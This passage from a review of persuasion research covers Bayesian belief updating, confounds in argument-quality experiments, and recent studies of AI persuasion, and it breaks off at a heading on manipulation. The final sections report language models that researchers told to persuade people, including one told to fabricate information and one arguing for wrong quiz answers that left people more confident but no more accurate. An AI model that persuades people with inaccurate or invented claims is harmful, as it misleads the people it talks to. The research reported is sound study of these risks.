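To decide whether a small response to evidence is too small, one needs a standard for the right response. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, supplies one. Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, write it like this, where h is the claim and e the evidence:

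p(h | e) = p(h) × p(e | h) / [p(h) × p(e | h) + p(not h) × p(e | not h)]

The reader starts with a prior belief in a claim, p(h). Evidence should raise that belief if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. The greater this contrast, the more diagnostic the evidence is. McGuire's equation starts from the reader's belief given the evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives what that belief should be.

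Suppose a student thinks there is a 40% chance that the exam would raise grades. She believes a large study would probably find a rise if the exam worked and would seldom find one if it didn't. A testimonial from someone who credits the exam for her own good grade is much weaker evidence, because some students will do well even if the exam does nothing, and a writer can pick one of them to quote.

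| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the exam works | Chance if it doesn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large study | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| One testimony | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

For the study, the calculation is 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84, so her probability should rise from 0.4 to 0.84. The testimony should change it only a little.

These figures apply if she trusts the source. Suppose instead that she thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is unreliable, and that an unreliable source would offer such evidence 90% of the time whether or not the exam works. The study then raises her belief only to 0.53, and the testimony raises it only to 0.43. Her distrust reduces the difference between the two results from 0.34 to 0.10.

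A student who responds almost equally to a large study and a testimony may therefore be reasoning well. That could be true of the students who read the one-sided article in the second exam experiment, if they had little trust in it.

Firm opinions also reduce the effect of the quality of the support. A reader who already gives the claim a 0.95 probability, and trusts the source, should end up at 0.99 after the study and 0.97 after the testimony. Šorm chose claims on which people had no firm opinion, which allowed the quality of the support to make a larger difference.

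### Evidence and source together

Madsen and Wong compared the Bayesian account with the elaboration likelihood model, which they took to predict that careful readers respond to arguments and careless readers to the source. On the Bayesian account, both groups should respond to the arguments and the source, and the effect of the evidence should depend on how reliable the source is.

In an online experiment, 260 people read dialogues in which a man advised a woman to buy headphones or hiking shoes, invest in a stock or bet on a horse. He gave statistics or a personal opinion, and was either honest and knowledgeable or deceptive and reliant on someone with little relevant expertise. Some participants read that the woman was experienced and had a lot at stake, and others that she was inexperienced and had little at stake. They then judged how likely she was to follow his advice.

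Madsen and Wong measured belief change from an assumed starting point of 0.5. On average, strong arguments raised the judged probability by 0.11 and weak ones lowered it by 0.01. A reliable source raised it by 0.26 and an unreliable one lowered it by 0.17. Both effects appeared whether or not the woman had the motivation and ability to think carefully. A statistical model that included these two factors explained 56% of the variation in the answers, compared with 55% for a model without them.

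When the woman was motivated and able, the strength of the arguments also mattered more if the man making them was reliable. The difference between strong and weak arguments was 0.19 for a reliable man and 0.08 for an unreliable one, which fits the idea that distrust makes good evidence less useful. There was no sign of this interaction when she had little motivation or ability, and the Bayesian account does not explain why.

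This was a weak test of the elaboration likelihood model. Madsen and Wong varied how carefully a fictional woman would think rather than how carefully their participants read, and they acknowledge that this may not be ideal. Participants were predicting what someone else would do, and may have expected everyone to prefer statistics from an honest expert. Petty and Cacioppo's model also allows careful readers to treat a source's reliability as relevant information, so an effect of source on these readers doesn't contradict it.

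The large effect of the source is also hard to interpret, because the dialogues varied honesty and expertise in separate statements but argument quality in only one, and the statement about expertise came last. The experiment does suggest that people expect both evidence and source to influence others.

### When people rate the arguments they agree with

Experimenters often check their messages by asking people how good the arguments are. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) found that these ratings depend heavily on whether people already accept the conclusion (*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*).

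In the first of three experiments described in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), Americans rated how true they found eight political claims, such as "abortion should be legal", and then rated an argument for each. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People gave higher ratings to good arguments and to arguments for claims they believed, but the effect of belief was roughly three times that of argument quality.

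In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their own opinions. The result was the same, which suggests that people didn't rate the arguments this way because they had just stated their opinions. The third experiment included arguments that gave evidence both for and against their conclusion. The left-wing and right-wing versions used nearly the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics.

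Deans-Browne and Singmann's figure of three times compares the largest effect of belief with the largest effect of quality, so it depends on how far apart people's beliefs are and how bad the bad arguments are. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 112 people rated good and inconsistent arguments on a six-point scale. They rated the good arguments 0.68 points higher. Each step on the seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points, so the difference between "extremely false" and "extremely true" was 1.2 points, less than twice the effect of quality. Between people one step either side of neutral, the difference would be only 0.4 points.

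Deans-Browne and colleagues point out that an effect of prior belief isn't necessarily irrational. In Bayes' theorem, a reader's prior affects what she should believe after seeing the evidence, though not how diagnostic the evidence is. Her prior can also affect whether she trusts the evidence. Someone with good reasons to think that gun control doesn't work may sensibly doubt an unfamiliar statistic to the contrary. This defence is less convincing for the inconsistent arguments, because the same mixed evidence can't strongly support both conclusions. Participants seem to have judged, at least in part, whether the conclusion was right.

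In the later experiment, prior belief did not make people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. The gap in ratings between good and inconsistent arguments was about the same whatever people believed, which also counts against the idea that opponents look harder for flaws. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, had reduced each rating to a simple judgement of strong or weak and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. The answer may therefore depend on the method of analysis.

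An experimenter can still use ratings to compare two versions of an argument for the same claim. If she assigns the versions at random, the two groups should have similar prior beliefs, and a difference in average ratings will reflect the versions. Ratings are much less useful for comparing arguments on different topics, because an argument for a popular proposal could score higher than a better argument for an unpopular one.

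Even a clear difference between versions may show only that people can see the weakness when asked to look for it. Šorm's participants could tell that a source had the wrong expertise, but this hardly affected their agreement.

Ratings are least trustworthy when people give them after they have been persuaded. Suppose a message's fluent prose moves a reader two steps up the belief scale. If her new belief affects her ratings as much as existing beliefs did in the later experiment, she will rate the message's arguments 0.4 points higher, more than half the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one. An experimenter could then mistake her approval of the arguments for the reason she changed her mind. Deans-Browne and Singmann measured only beliefs that people already held, so nobody knows yet whether new beliefs have the same effect. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the next step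 was to change people's beliefs directly and see whether their evaluations change too.

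## Argument number, length and specificity as confounds

To weaken the evidence for higher salaries, Hustinx and colleagues replaced six universities with one vocational college. A student might have found the six universities more convincing because a vocational college is poor evidence about university graduates, or just because six is a larger number. Strong and weak messages often differ in features like this, which can affect persuasion whether or not the argument is any better. The most common are the number of arguments, the length of the message, and its specificity, such as whether it gives exact figures and names its sources. All three can confound an experiment meant to vary only the merit of an argument.

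### What each feature adds

In Fishbein's formula, an attitude is a sum over consequences, so each additional benefit raises it. If a student values the salary argument at 1.8 and the enrolment argument at 0.3, six arguments like the enrolment one would move her as much as the salary argument, even though she finds none of the six strong.

But the six benefits have to be different. A writer can present higher salaries, better job offers and faster promotion as three arguments when they are largely the same benefit. A reader who counts each in full will overestimate how desirable the exam is.

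More arguments can also raise perceived likelihood if they all support the same consequence. Šorm's readers reasonably agreed more with a claim when the text gave two examples instead of one. *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness* (Pozharliev, 2025) suggests that more arguments make a purchase seem less risky when people buy the product for its usefulness, but not when they buy it for pleasure.

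Length can affect readers who assess neither desirability nor likelihood. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, discuss a rule of thumb that makes long messages more persuasive than short ones. Readers who rely on this rule should respond little to argument quality, because judging quality requires examining the content. The rule had some basis when people with little to say had to work quite hard to fill a page, but length is much weaker evidence of substance when a language model can fill the page in seconds.

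Exact figures and named sources mainly affect how well an argument seems to support the likelihood of the outcome it describes. "Grades rose by 31%" suggests that somebody measured the grades, whereas "grades rose" could be an impression. But the figure also specifies the size of the benefit, which affects desirability. It could make the argument less attractive to a reader who had imagined a larger rise.

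### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, tested argument number and quality together. Students read three or nine arguments for a senior comprehensive exam, either all strong or all weak. Petty and Cacioppo made sure the strong and weak sets were about equally easy to understand. Some students read that the exam would begin the next year, and others that it would begin in ten years. The students rated the exam on four nine-point scales and listed their thoughts.

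Among students with little at stake, nine arguments persuaded more than three, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. Among students who expected to face the exam themselves, nine strong arguments persuaded more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded less than three weak ones. Petty and Cacioppo argue that the uninvolved students used the number of arguments as a cue, while the involved students thought about what the arguments said.

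Some invented numbers illustrate how the two kinds of reader produce this pattern. Suppose a careful reader's attitude rises by 0.3 for each strong argument and falls by 0.1 for each weak one. Another reader only counts arguments, so her attitude rises by 0.1 for each one, strong or weak.

| Message | Careful reader | Reader who only counts |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong arguments | +0.9 | +0.3 |
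| Nine strong arguments | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| Three weak arguments | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Nine weak arguments | −0.9 | +0.9 |

If an experimenter put nine arguments in the strong message and three in the weak one, a reader who only counts arguments would prefer the strong message by 0.6 points. She would seem to be responding to argument quality even though she had considered none of the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo avoided this confound by comparing messages with equal numbers of arguments.

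The number of arguments affects the gap between strong and weak messages even when both contain the same number. The careful reader's gap is 1.2 points with three arguments and 3.6 points with nine, although she thinks equally hard about each argument. Researchers who use the gap to measure how much people are thinking therefore can't compare an experiment with three arguments to one with nine.

The drop in agreement when weak arguments increase from three to nine is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the weak exam arguments, such as the one about anxiety, describe drawbacks of the exam.

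In an earlier experiment, reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) found a different pattern. A likable or unlikable communicator gave either two or six arguments. Involved participants expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and uninvolved participants expected to discuss a different one. Six arguments persuaded the involved participants more than two did, which agrees with the 1984 result if the arguments were reasonably good. But the number of arguments made no difference to the uninvolved participants, whereas it served as a cue for uninvolved participants in 1984.

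Chaiken tripled the number of arguments, and so did Petty and Cacioppo, so the size of the change doesn't explain why their results differ. Perhaps Chaiken's uninvolved participants didn't need to count arguments because they could more easily decide by whether they liked the communicator.

*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, published in 1987, again compared three arguments with nine. It created involvement by letting students vote on the questions for their own final exam. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant overall effect, possibly because the arguments turned out to be of moderate quality. If careful readers find about as much to object to as to like in each argument, adding six more won't change their attitude much.

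Adding arguments can increase persuasion, reduce it or have no effect, depending on how good the arguments are, how carefully people read them and perhaps what other cues they have. An experimenter who lets the number of arguments vary therefore can't correct for it afterwards by subtracting a standard amount.

### When a favourable argument backfires

Parental support is a small benefit of the exam, so according to Fishbein's formula, mentioning it should slightly improve a student's attitude. But she may infer that the exam's supporters have no better argument, and like the exam less. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

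*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) explains the effect as an inference about the person who chose the evidence. In its example, a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. Taken alone, the testimony is weak evidence of guilt. But the prosecutor wants a conviction and would have presented stronger evidence if it existed, so a juror may reasonably become more inclined to think the defendant innocent.

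Bayes' theorem accommodates this if the evidence, e, is that the prosecutor chose this witness, rather than simply what the witness said. Suppose the juror starts with a 50% belief in guilt. She thinks a prosecutor would rely on such a witness in 10% of cases where the defendant is guilty and 40% where the defendant is innocent, since a guilty defendant usually leaves better evidence. Her belief in guilt should then fall to 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2.

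The inference depends on what the speaker knows. Barnett and colleagues mention related work on faint praise, such as the remark that James has very good handwriting. The remark is damning from a teacher who knows James's work well, but not from someone who has only seen a postcard from him.

In a real trial or policy debate, people differ in what they already believe and in how strong they think a given argument is. Barnett and colleagues therefore invented a game, the Stick Contest, in which everyone can see how strong the evidence is. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge, who decides whether their average length is more or less than five inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each contestant can see all the sticks but may show the judge only one. If the contestant who wants "longer" shows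 a six-inch stick, that evidence is only slightly favourable.

The inference can matter a lot. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine. Before seeing any sticks, the judge should think there is a 47% chance that their average length is above five inches. If the contestant picked a stick at random, seeing a six-inch stick would raise this to 54%. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, seeing a six-inch stick means that none of the others is longer, and the chance falls to about 3%.

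The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect each contestant to show from a set measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. They then acted as judges, saw one stick and reported their belief on a slider, where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant who had shown the stick.

| What participants expected | Participants | Average belief after weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The contestant shows the strongest stick | 485 | 34.7 |
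| The contestant may show a weaker stick | 238 | 50.1 |

Weak evidence backfired only among people who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence, and had no effect on the others. Even the first group moved only from 50 to about 35, when fully assuming that contestants showed their longest stick would have taken them to about 3. Perhaps they thought contestants would usually but not always choose the longest stick, or they only partly worked out what that choice implied.

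A simpler explanation of the effect is that people have a minimum standard and count anything below it as evidence against the claim. Barnett and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the judgements, along with several versions of their own. Their best model did better, but its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The difference between the two groups of participants is better evidence, because a fixed standard doesn't explain it. But Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations rather than manipulating them, so the groups may also have differed in something else, such as attention.

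Readers may infer from weak arguments that a proposal's supporters had nothing better to offer, which complicates the use of such arguments in experiments. A student might rate parental support as mildly desirable and very likely, yet think less of the exam because of this inference. Neither rating would reveal her reason. If attitudes fall after a weak message, the experimenter needs to know whether readers took its arguments to be the best available.

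Barnett and colleagues tested a weak piece of evidence with nothing stronger before it. Adding a weak argument to strong ones is different, because a judge who has already seen a nine-inch stick can't conclude from a later six-inch stick that there are no long ones. If the extra weak argument still lowers persuasion, readers may be averaging the arguments, whereas the formula adds them. Three arguments worth 1.8 each have a sum of 5.4 and an average of 1.8. Adding three more worth 0.3 each raises the sum to 6.3 but lowers the average to 1.05. Some experiments have found that weak arguments dilute strong ones in this way, and others have not.

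### Words, figures and names in the exam arguments

The strong and weak sets contain the same number of arguments when researchers use them whole, but specificity is harder to rule out as a confound. The Duke University argument, which van Enschot and colleagues print in full, is 109 words long. It gives two percentages and the length of the study, and it names the university and the board that conducted the research. Its first three sentences use 64 words to describe the study and its results, while the claim that the exam would raise students' grades takes only about six.

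Much of this detail is unnecessary to the reasoning. One could replace the 64 words with these 25: "A recent study found that grades rose a great deal after one university introduced a comprehensive exam, and much less at comparable schools without one." This version omits the figures and names but keeps the comparison with similar schools, on which the reasoning mostly depends. If students found it much less convincing, they would be responding to the size of the effect, the chance to identify the source, or simply the appearance of precision.

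Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman mentioned statistics only when describing the strong arguments, which suggests that statistics are more common in that set. Named sources may be distributed more evenly. Van Enschot and colleagues quote O'Keefe's observation that the sets differ in the apparent self-interest of the sources they cite, so the weak arguments must cite sources too. The sets probably differ more in the quality of their sources than in the number.

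Better evidence doesn't always make an argument longer. In the first Nijmegen experiment, the flawed version of the claim about grades was longer because of the extra sentence about tutorials. If students had taken length as a sign of merit, they would have preferred that version. One extra sentence probably had little effect, but a confound of this kind can also hide a real difference in quality.

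### What explicit arguments and named sources are worth

In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe (2002) reports meta-analyses showing that people who argue openly and completely persuade more on average, even though every premise they state gives the audience something else to reject.

Some of the experiments he combined come close to isolating specificity. In 1955, Cathcart compared two speeches with the same evidence, one of which also named each source quoted and gave its place and date of publication. Munch, Boller and Swasy varied whether advertisements stated the principle connecting the evidence to the claim. Evans and colleagues gave people either general advice on looking after their teeth or detailed instructions. This last kind of specificity concerns what the audience should do, so it doesn't directly affect how good the reasons are.

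O'Keefe and Hoeken later reanalysed these experiments together with those on argument strength and amount of evidence. The last column of the table gives the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study of the same kind is expected to fall.

| Difference between the messages | Studies | Mean r | Expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources named or left out | 13 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
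| Recommendation specific or general | 18 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.35 |
| Conclusion stated or left out | 17 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Supporting argument explicit or implicit | 18 | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Arguments strong or weak | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More evidence or less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

A prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval, which describes only the average effect. The confidence interval for naming sources runs from 0.01 to 0.13, so we can be fairly sure that naming sources helps on average, but the next experiment could easily find that it does harm.

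The effects in the table are small, but so is the average difference between strong and weak arguments, at 0.19. If the effects of naming sources and of spelling out the argument added up, they would total about 0.21. An experimenter could then obtain a typical "argument strength" effect by naming sources and spelling out the argument in only one version, without improving the consequence or the underlying evidence. Some of the 0.19 may itself come from such differences in explicitness, since researchers have often put more figures in their strong arguments.

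These averages also give a scale for judging any single manipulation. O'Keefe and Hoeken found a median interval from −0.16 to 0.37 across all 30 choices they reviewed, and for 28 of the 30 the interval included zero. Specifying the conditions, such as the kind of audience or request, hardly made the results more consistent. Of 93 effects that they calculated under one such condition, 90 still had intervals that included zero. So an r of 0.15 from one pair of messages is an effect of ordinary size that might well disappear or reverse with another pair.

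The r describes the difference between two versions of a message, so it can be small even when both are very effective. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, combined studies of the effect of supporting information, and O'Keefe and Hoeken took their studies on amount of evidence from his work. A message with more evidence is usually also longer and contains more figures and names, so the measured effect may not come from the evidence alone.

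Exact figures are the least understood of these features. O'Keefe had also combined studies that varied whether a message gave quantities, but the later review left them out because there were fewer than ten.

The name of a source may itself be a reason to believe or doubt a claim. A reader who learns that a claim about teaching comes from the Ministry of Education can judge whether the Ministry is likely to know and whether it has an interest in the answer. A reader who is merely impressed that there is a source will respond to the Ministry in the same way. The two should respond differently to a poor source, since its name should make the thoughtful reader more doubtful. However, most of the experiments named sources that people would probably respect. O'Keefe knew of only a few that used poorer sources, and their results were inconsistent.

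### What an experimenter can hold constant

An experimenter can easily keep the number of arguments, the consequences they mention and the stated probability the same in both versions. For example, she can write three arguments about grades, teaching and salaries in each and say "will" throughout. Replacing figures and named sources instead of deleting them also keeps their number equal, as when one version cites the Ministry and the other cites a teacher in Ghent.

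Length is harder to control because some evidence takes more words to state. In the Duke argument, a 15-word sentence says what happened at similar schools. Removing it makes the argument both weaker and shorter. The experimenter could replace it with 15 words about the university's history, but that gives readers something irrelevant to think about, and they might find the weaker version less persuasive because it rambles.

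It is often better to replace a detail with a worse one. Šorm did this by changing the subject of an expert's thesis or the expert's employer. In the Duke argument, one could change "comparable schools" to "unselective schools". This would keep the length, figures and named institutions the same but make the comparison much less informative, since unselective schools may differ from Duke in many ways.

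Changing the figure for the other schools from 8% to 30% would separate likelihood from desirability less cleanly. The length and the number of figures would stay the same, and Duke's grades would still rise by 31%. But a careful reader would attribute only about one percentage point of that rise to the exam, so the promised benefit would be smaller as well as less certain.

Readers can easily miss a single replaced word, but a larger, more noticeable change usually also alters the argument's length or amount of detail.

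The same fact can have different effects depending on how it is worded. O'Keefe (2006), in *Normatively Responsible Advocacy*, points out that people judge an operation more favourably when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. Both versions contain one percentage and describe the same risk. He warns against assuming that an argument can be securely separated from its wording. An experimenter can reduce this problem by writing many pairs of messages on different topics, so that the result doesn't depend on how one message is phrased.

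When an experimenter can't hold a feature constant, she can vary it separately, as Petty and Cacioppo did with the number of arguments. To vary length, she can write long and short versions of both the good and the poor evidence. If readers go only by length, the long versions will be more persuasive whatever the evidence, but if they weigh the evidence, the good evidence will be more persuasive at either length. Every reader counts towards both comparisons, so the design needs no more participants than an experiment on evidence alone, unless the experimenter also wants to know whether the quality of the evidence matters more in a longer message.

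## What recent AI persuasion experiments varied

Researchers who study AI persuasion have mostly let the number, length, specificity and quality of the arguments change together. They wanted to know how persuasive the models are and which instructions make them more persuasive, and neither question depends much on which part of an argument persuades people. Identifying that part is much more important for testing whether people are responding to reasons.

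### Counting claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 responses from about 42,000 adults in the UK. Participants talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, including some of the strongest available in May 2025. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

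Each model also received one of eight randomly chosen instructions on how to persuade. The basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing. The most successful instruction, to present a lot of high-quality facts and evidence, raised agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the person's views first both did worse than the basic instruction.

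To explain this, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify the claims, and its counts correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87). Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77 but a very wide interval (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of agreement.

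Each claim adds one to this count, whatever its role in the argument. Suppose a model argues that a city should lower its speed limit, and says that a similar city did so in 2016, that injuries there fell by a fifth, that injuries in neighbouring cities stayed the same, and that most residents want quieter streets. These claims raise density by four. The two about injuries support likelihood, because together they are evidence that the lower limit reduces injuries. The date only makes the story more specific, and the claim about quieter streets concerns the desirability of a different consequence.

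Density measures the number of claims and, to some extent, their specificity, since nobody can check a vague claim. It measures support for likelihood only when the additional claims are relevant evidence. The successful instruction asked for both quantity and quality, so we can't tell from its success which of them persuaded people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomised the models' instructions rather than the number of claims. A model told to present facts may also sound more confident, stay closer to the subject and ask fewer questions. The figure of 0.30 points per claim includes the effects of any such differences.

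Another of their results suggests that the number of claims only partly explains persuasion. They trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, had the first model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. With two open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest presumably came from other features of the chosen replies, such as more relevant evidence, more attractive consequences or better wording.

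Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between all their conditions. That is a lot for a simple count, but the count could reflect several parts of argument strength. Their experiment varied the amount of information, its specificity, and probably the support for the likelihood of the consequences. Desirability could also have varied, because the models chose which consequences to mention.

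### Taking the facts away

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed facts and arguments from AI conversations and measured how persuasive the conversations still were. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their reasons for believing it, and an AI summarised the theory in one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of chat with an AI that argued against it.

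The claim that NASA faked the moon landings is about what happened, not a reason to do something. A believer might enjoy the theory or be proud of seeing through the official story, but neither makes the theory more probable. Desirability therefore has little legitimate role here, and the experiment is mainly about likelihood.

The table shows the conditions that changed what the AI wrote. The first study used GPT-4 and the second used the newer GPT-5.2.

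| Condition | What the AI did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First study: baseline | Argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| First study: Just-the-Facts | Informed people, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| First study: Concise | Persuaded in as few words as possible | 13.8 |
| First study: No Facts | Persuaded without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second study: baseline | Argued against the theory with evidence | 14.6 |
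| Second study: Single Message | Wrote one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second study: control | Chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Apart from the control, only the No Facts condition differed clearly from its study's baseline. In two further conditions, belief fell by 9.1 points when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 points when they presented the conversation as a debate. Both results were close to the baseline. But most conditions in the first study had about 130 people, so it was likely to detect only differences of at least six or seven points.

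In the No Facts condition, the AI still told people that the theory was false, but it was told not to use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason. It made about 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. It told stories, drew analogies and appealed to people's feelings, for example by asking them to think about the victims of 9/11. In 19% of its first messages, it suggested that the theory might weigh on the believer or hurt other people. This argument from consequences may give someone a reason to wish she didn't believe the theory, without giving her any reason to think it is false.

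The Concise condition helps separate the effect of evidence from the effect of quantity. The AI wrote about half as many words as in the baseline (588 compared with 1,226) and made about a third fewer claims (17.7 compared with 26.2). At Hackenburg and colleagues' rate of 0.30 points per claim, 8.5 fewer claims should have made the conversation about 2.6 points less persuasive. After adjustment for initial belief, it was 2.7 points more persuasive than the baseline, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, which excludes the predicted loss.

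The comparison is rough, because a rate from political issues may not apply to conspiracy theories. But the AI shortened its messages mainly by cutting its attempts to build rapport, and kept most of its rebuttals. Perhaps the first dozen relevant claims persuade people much more than the next dozen.

The single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, a 200-word message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. Conversations usually contain more information than single messages, so the remaining difference may not come from the back-and-forth.

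Costello and colleagues asked participants in the first study to explain their reactions. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief hadn't fallen complained of too little depth or evidence, and some thought the AI was biased.

These answers are only moderately good evidence. People gave them after changing their minds, and people rate arguments more highly when they agree with the conclusion. They may also prefer to think that facts changed their minds. But the others brought up the evidence too, to complain about it, which gives these answers some support.

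The contrast with the No Facts condition is much better evidence that likelihood support matters. Costello and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, who found that AI canvassers in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections became far less persuasive without factual claims. But Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their No Facts instruction removed several things at once, including facts, sources and precision. It also removed reasoning, so the AI could not point out that a theory contradicted itself.

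The experiment varied whether there was any likelihood support, but no condition replaced good evidence with poor evidence. A reader who is persuaded by anything that includes a date, a temperature and the name of an institute would therefore respond the same way as a reader who weighed the evidence. Both would change their minds in the baseline condition but not in the No Facts condition.

### Apparent and actual support

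Telling these two readers apart requires distinguishing how strong the support for a claim seems from how strong it is. An invented study of 10,000 patients can look impressive to a reader who can't check it, even though it gives the claim no actual support.

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in their conversations, and it rated 81% as more accurate than inaccurate. But the instruction to use facts and evidence made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62% with this instruction and 78% with other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the shares were 56% and 70% in one study, and 72% and 82% in another.

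With the information instruction, this version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other instructions. If the counts were 25 and 10, the information instruction would produce about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones (at 62% accuracy), and the others about 8 and 2 (at 78%). Readers would therefore have received about twice as many true claims with the information instruction, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded them.

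Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed one model to use fabricated information. This made it no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information instruction (a difference of −0.73 points, not significant). However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so participants read nearly the same mixture of true and false claims under both instructions. A change that small can't be expected to affect persuasion.

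They also compared conditions with the same total number of claims and found no sign that more false ones made a conversation more persuasive. If readers could recognise false claims, conversations with more of them should have been less persuasive. If the proportion of false claims really made no difference, a false claim persuaded people as well as a true one.

Accuracy is also only one part of actual support. A fact-checker would approve the claim that a city lowered its speed limit in 2016 even if the lower limit did not contribute to the fall in injuries.

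A quiz is a more direct test because its questions have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers also won bonuses, and nobody was allowed to search the web.

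| Persuader | Right answers | Odds of a right answer, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | |
| AI arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | 2.0 times as high |
| AI arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 1.9 times as low |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | 1.5 times as high |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 1.4 times as low |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. A 70.2% chance of a right answer equals odds of about 2.4 to 1. Odds are useful here because, in Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by the same factor whatever those odds were at the start. By this measure, readers found the AI's case for a wrong answer about as strong as its case for a right one.

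This is only approximate, since the percentages average over many people and questions. When Liu and colleagues left out 12 questions that nearly everyone got right without the AI, it raised accuracy by 15.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 10.9 when arguing for wrong ones. It may therefore have been somewhat harder to persuade people of wrong answers than the table suggests. Some people may have resisted because they already knew the answer, even if they saw no flaw in the argument. Someone who knows the capital of Australia will resist even a very good argument for Sydney.

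Conversations with an AI persuader made quiz takers considerably more confident in their answers without making those answers any better on average. Over both kinds of question, people with a persuader got about 69% right, almost the same as people working alone, but they rated their confidence at an average of 78.9 out of 100, compared with 66.5.

Participants could not check what the AI told them, and they knew only that their partner might or might not be helpful. Because the researchers chose at random which side the persuader argued, its recommendation alone carried no information about the right answer. Only the content of the arguments could help, and people who know nothing about a question can judge that content only by how plausible it seems.

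The AI may also have had advantages unrelated to evidence. Its messages averaged 29 words, compared with 13 for the human persuaders, and used more difficult words, which Liu and colleagues suggest may have made it seem more expert.

Liu and colleagues varied which answer the persuader argued for and whether that answer was true, but they didn't compare good and poor evidence for the same answer. Desirability played little part, since a quiz taker has no reason to want one answer to be right. The experiment shows that an AI can produce enough apparent support to change people's answers even when the actual evidence supports a different answer.

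### Adding manipulation to the argument

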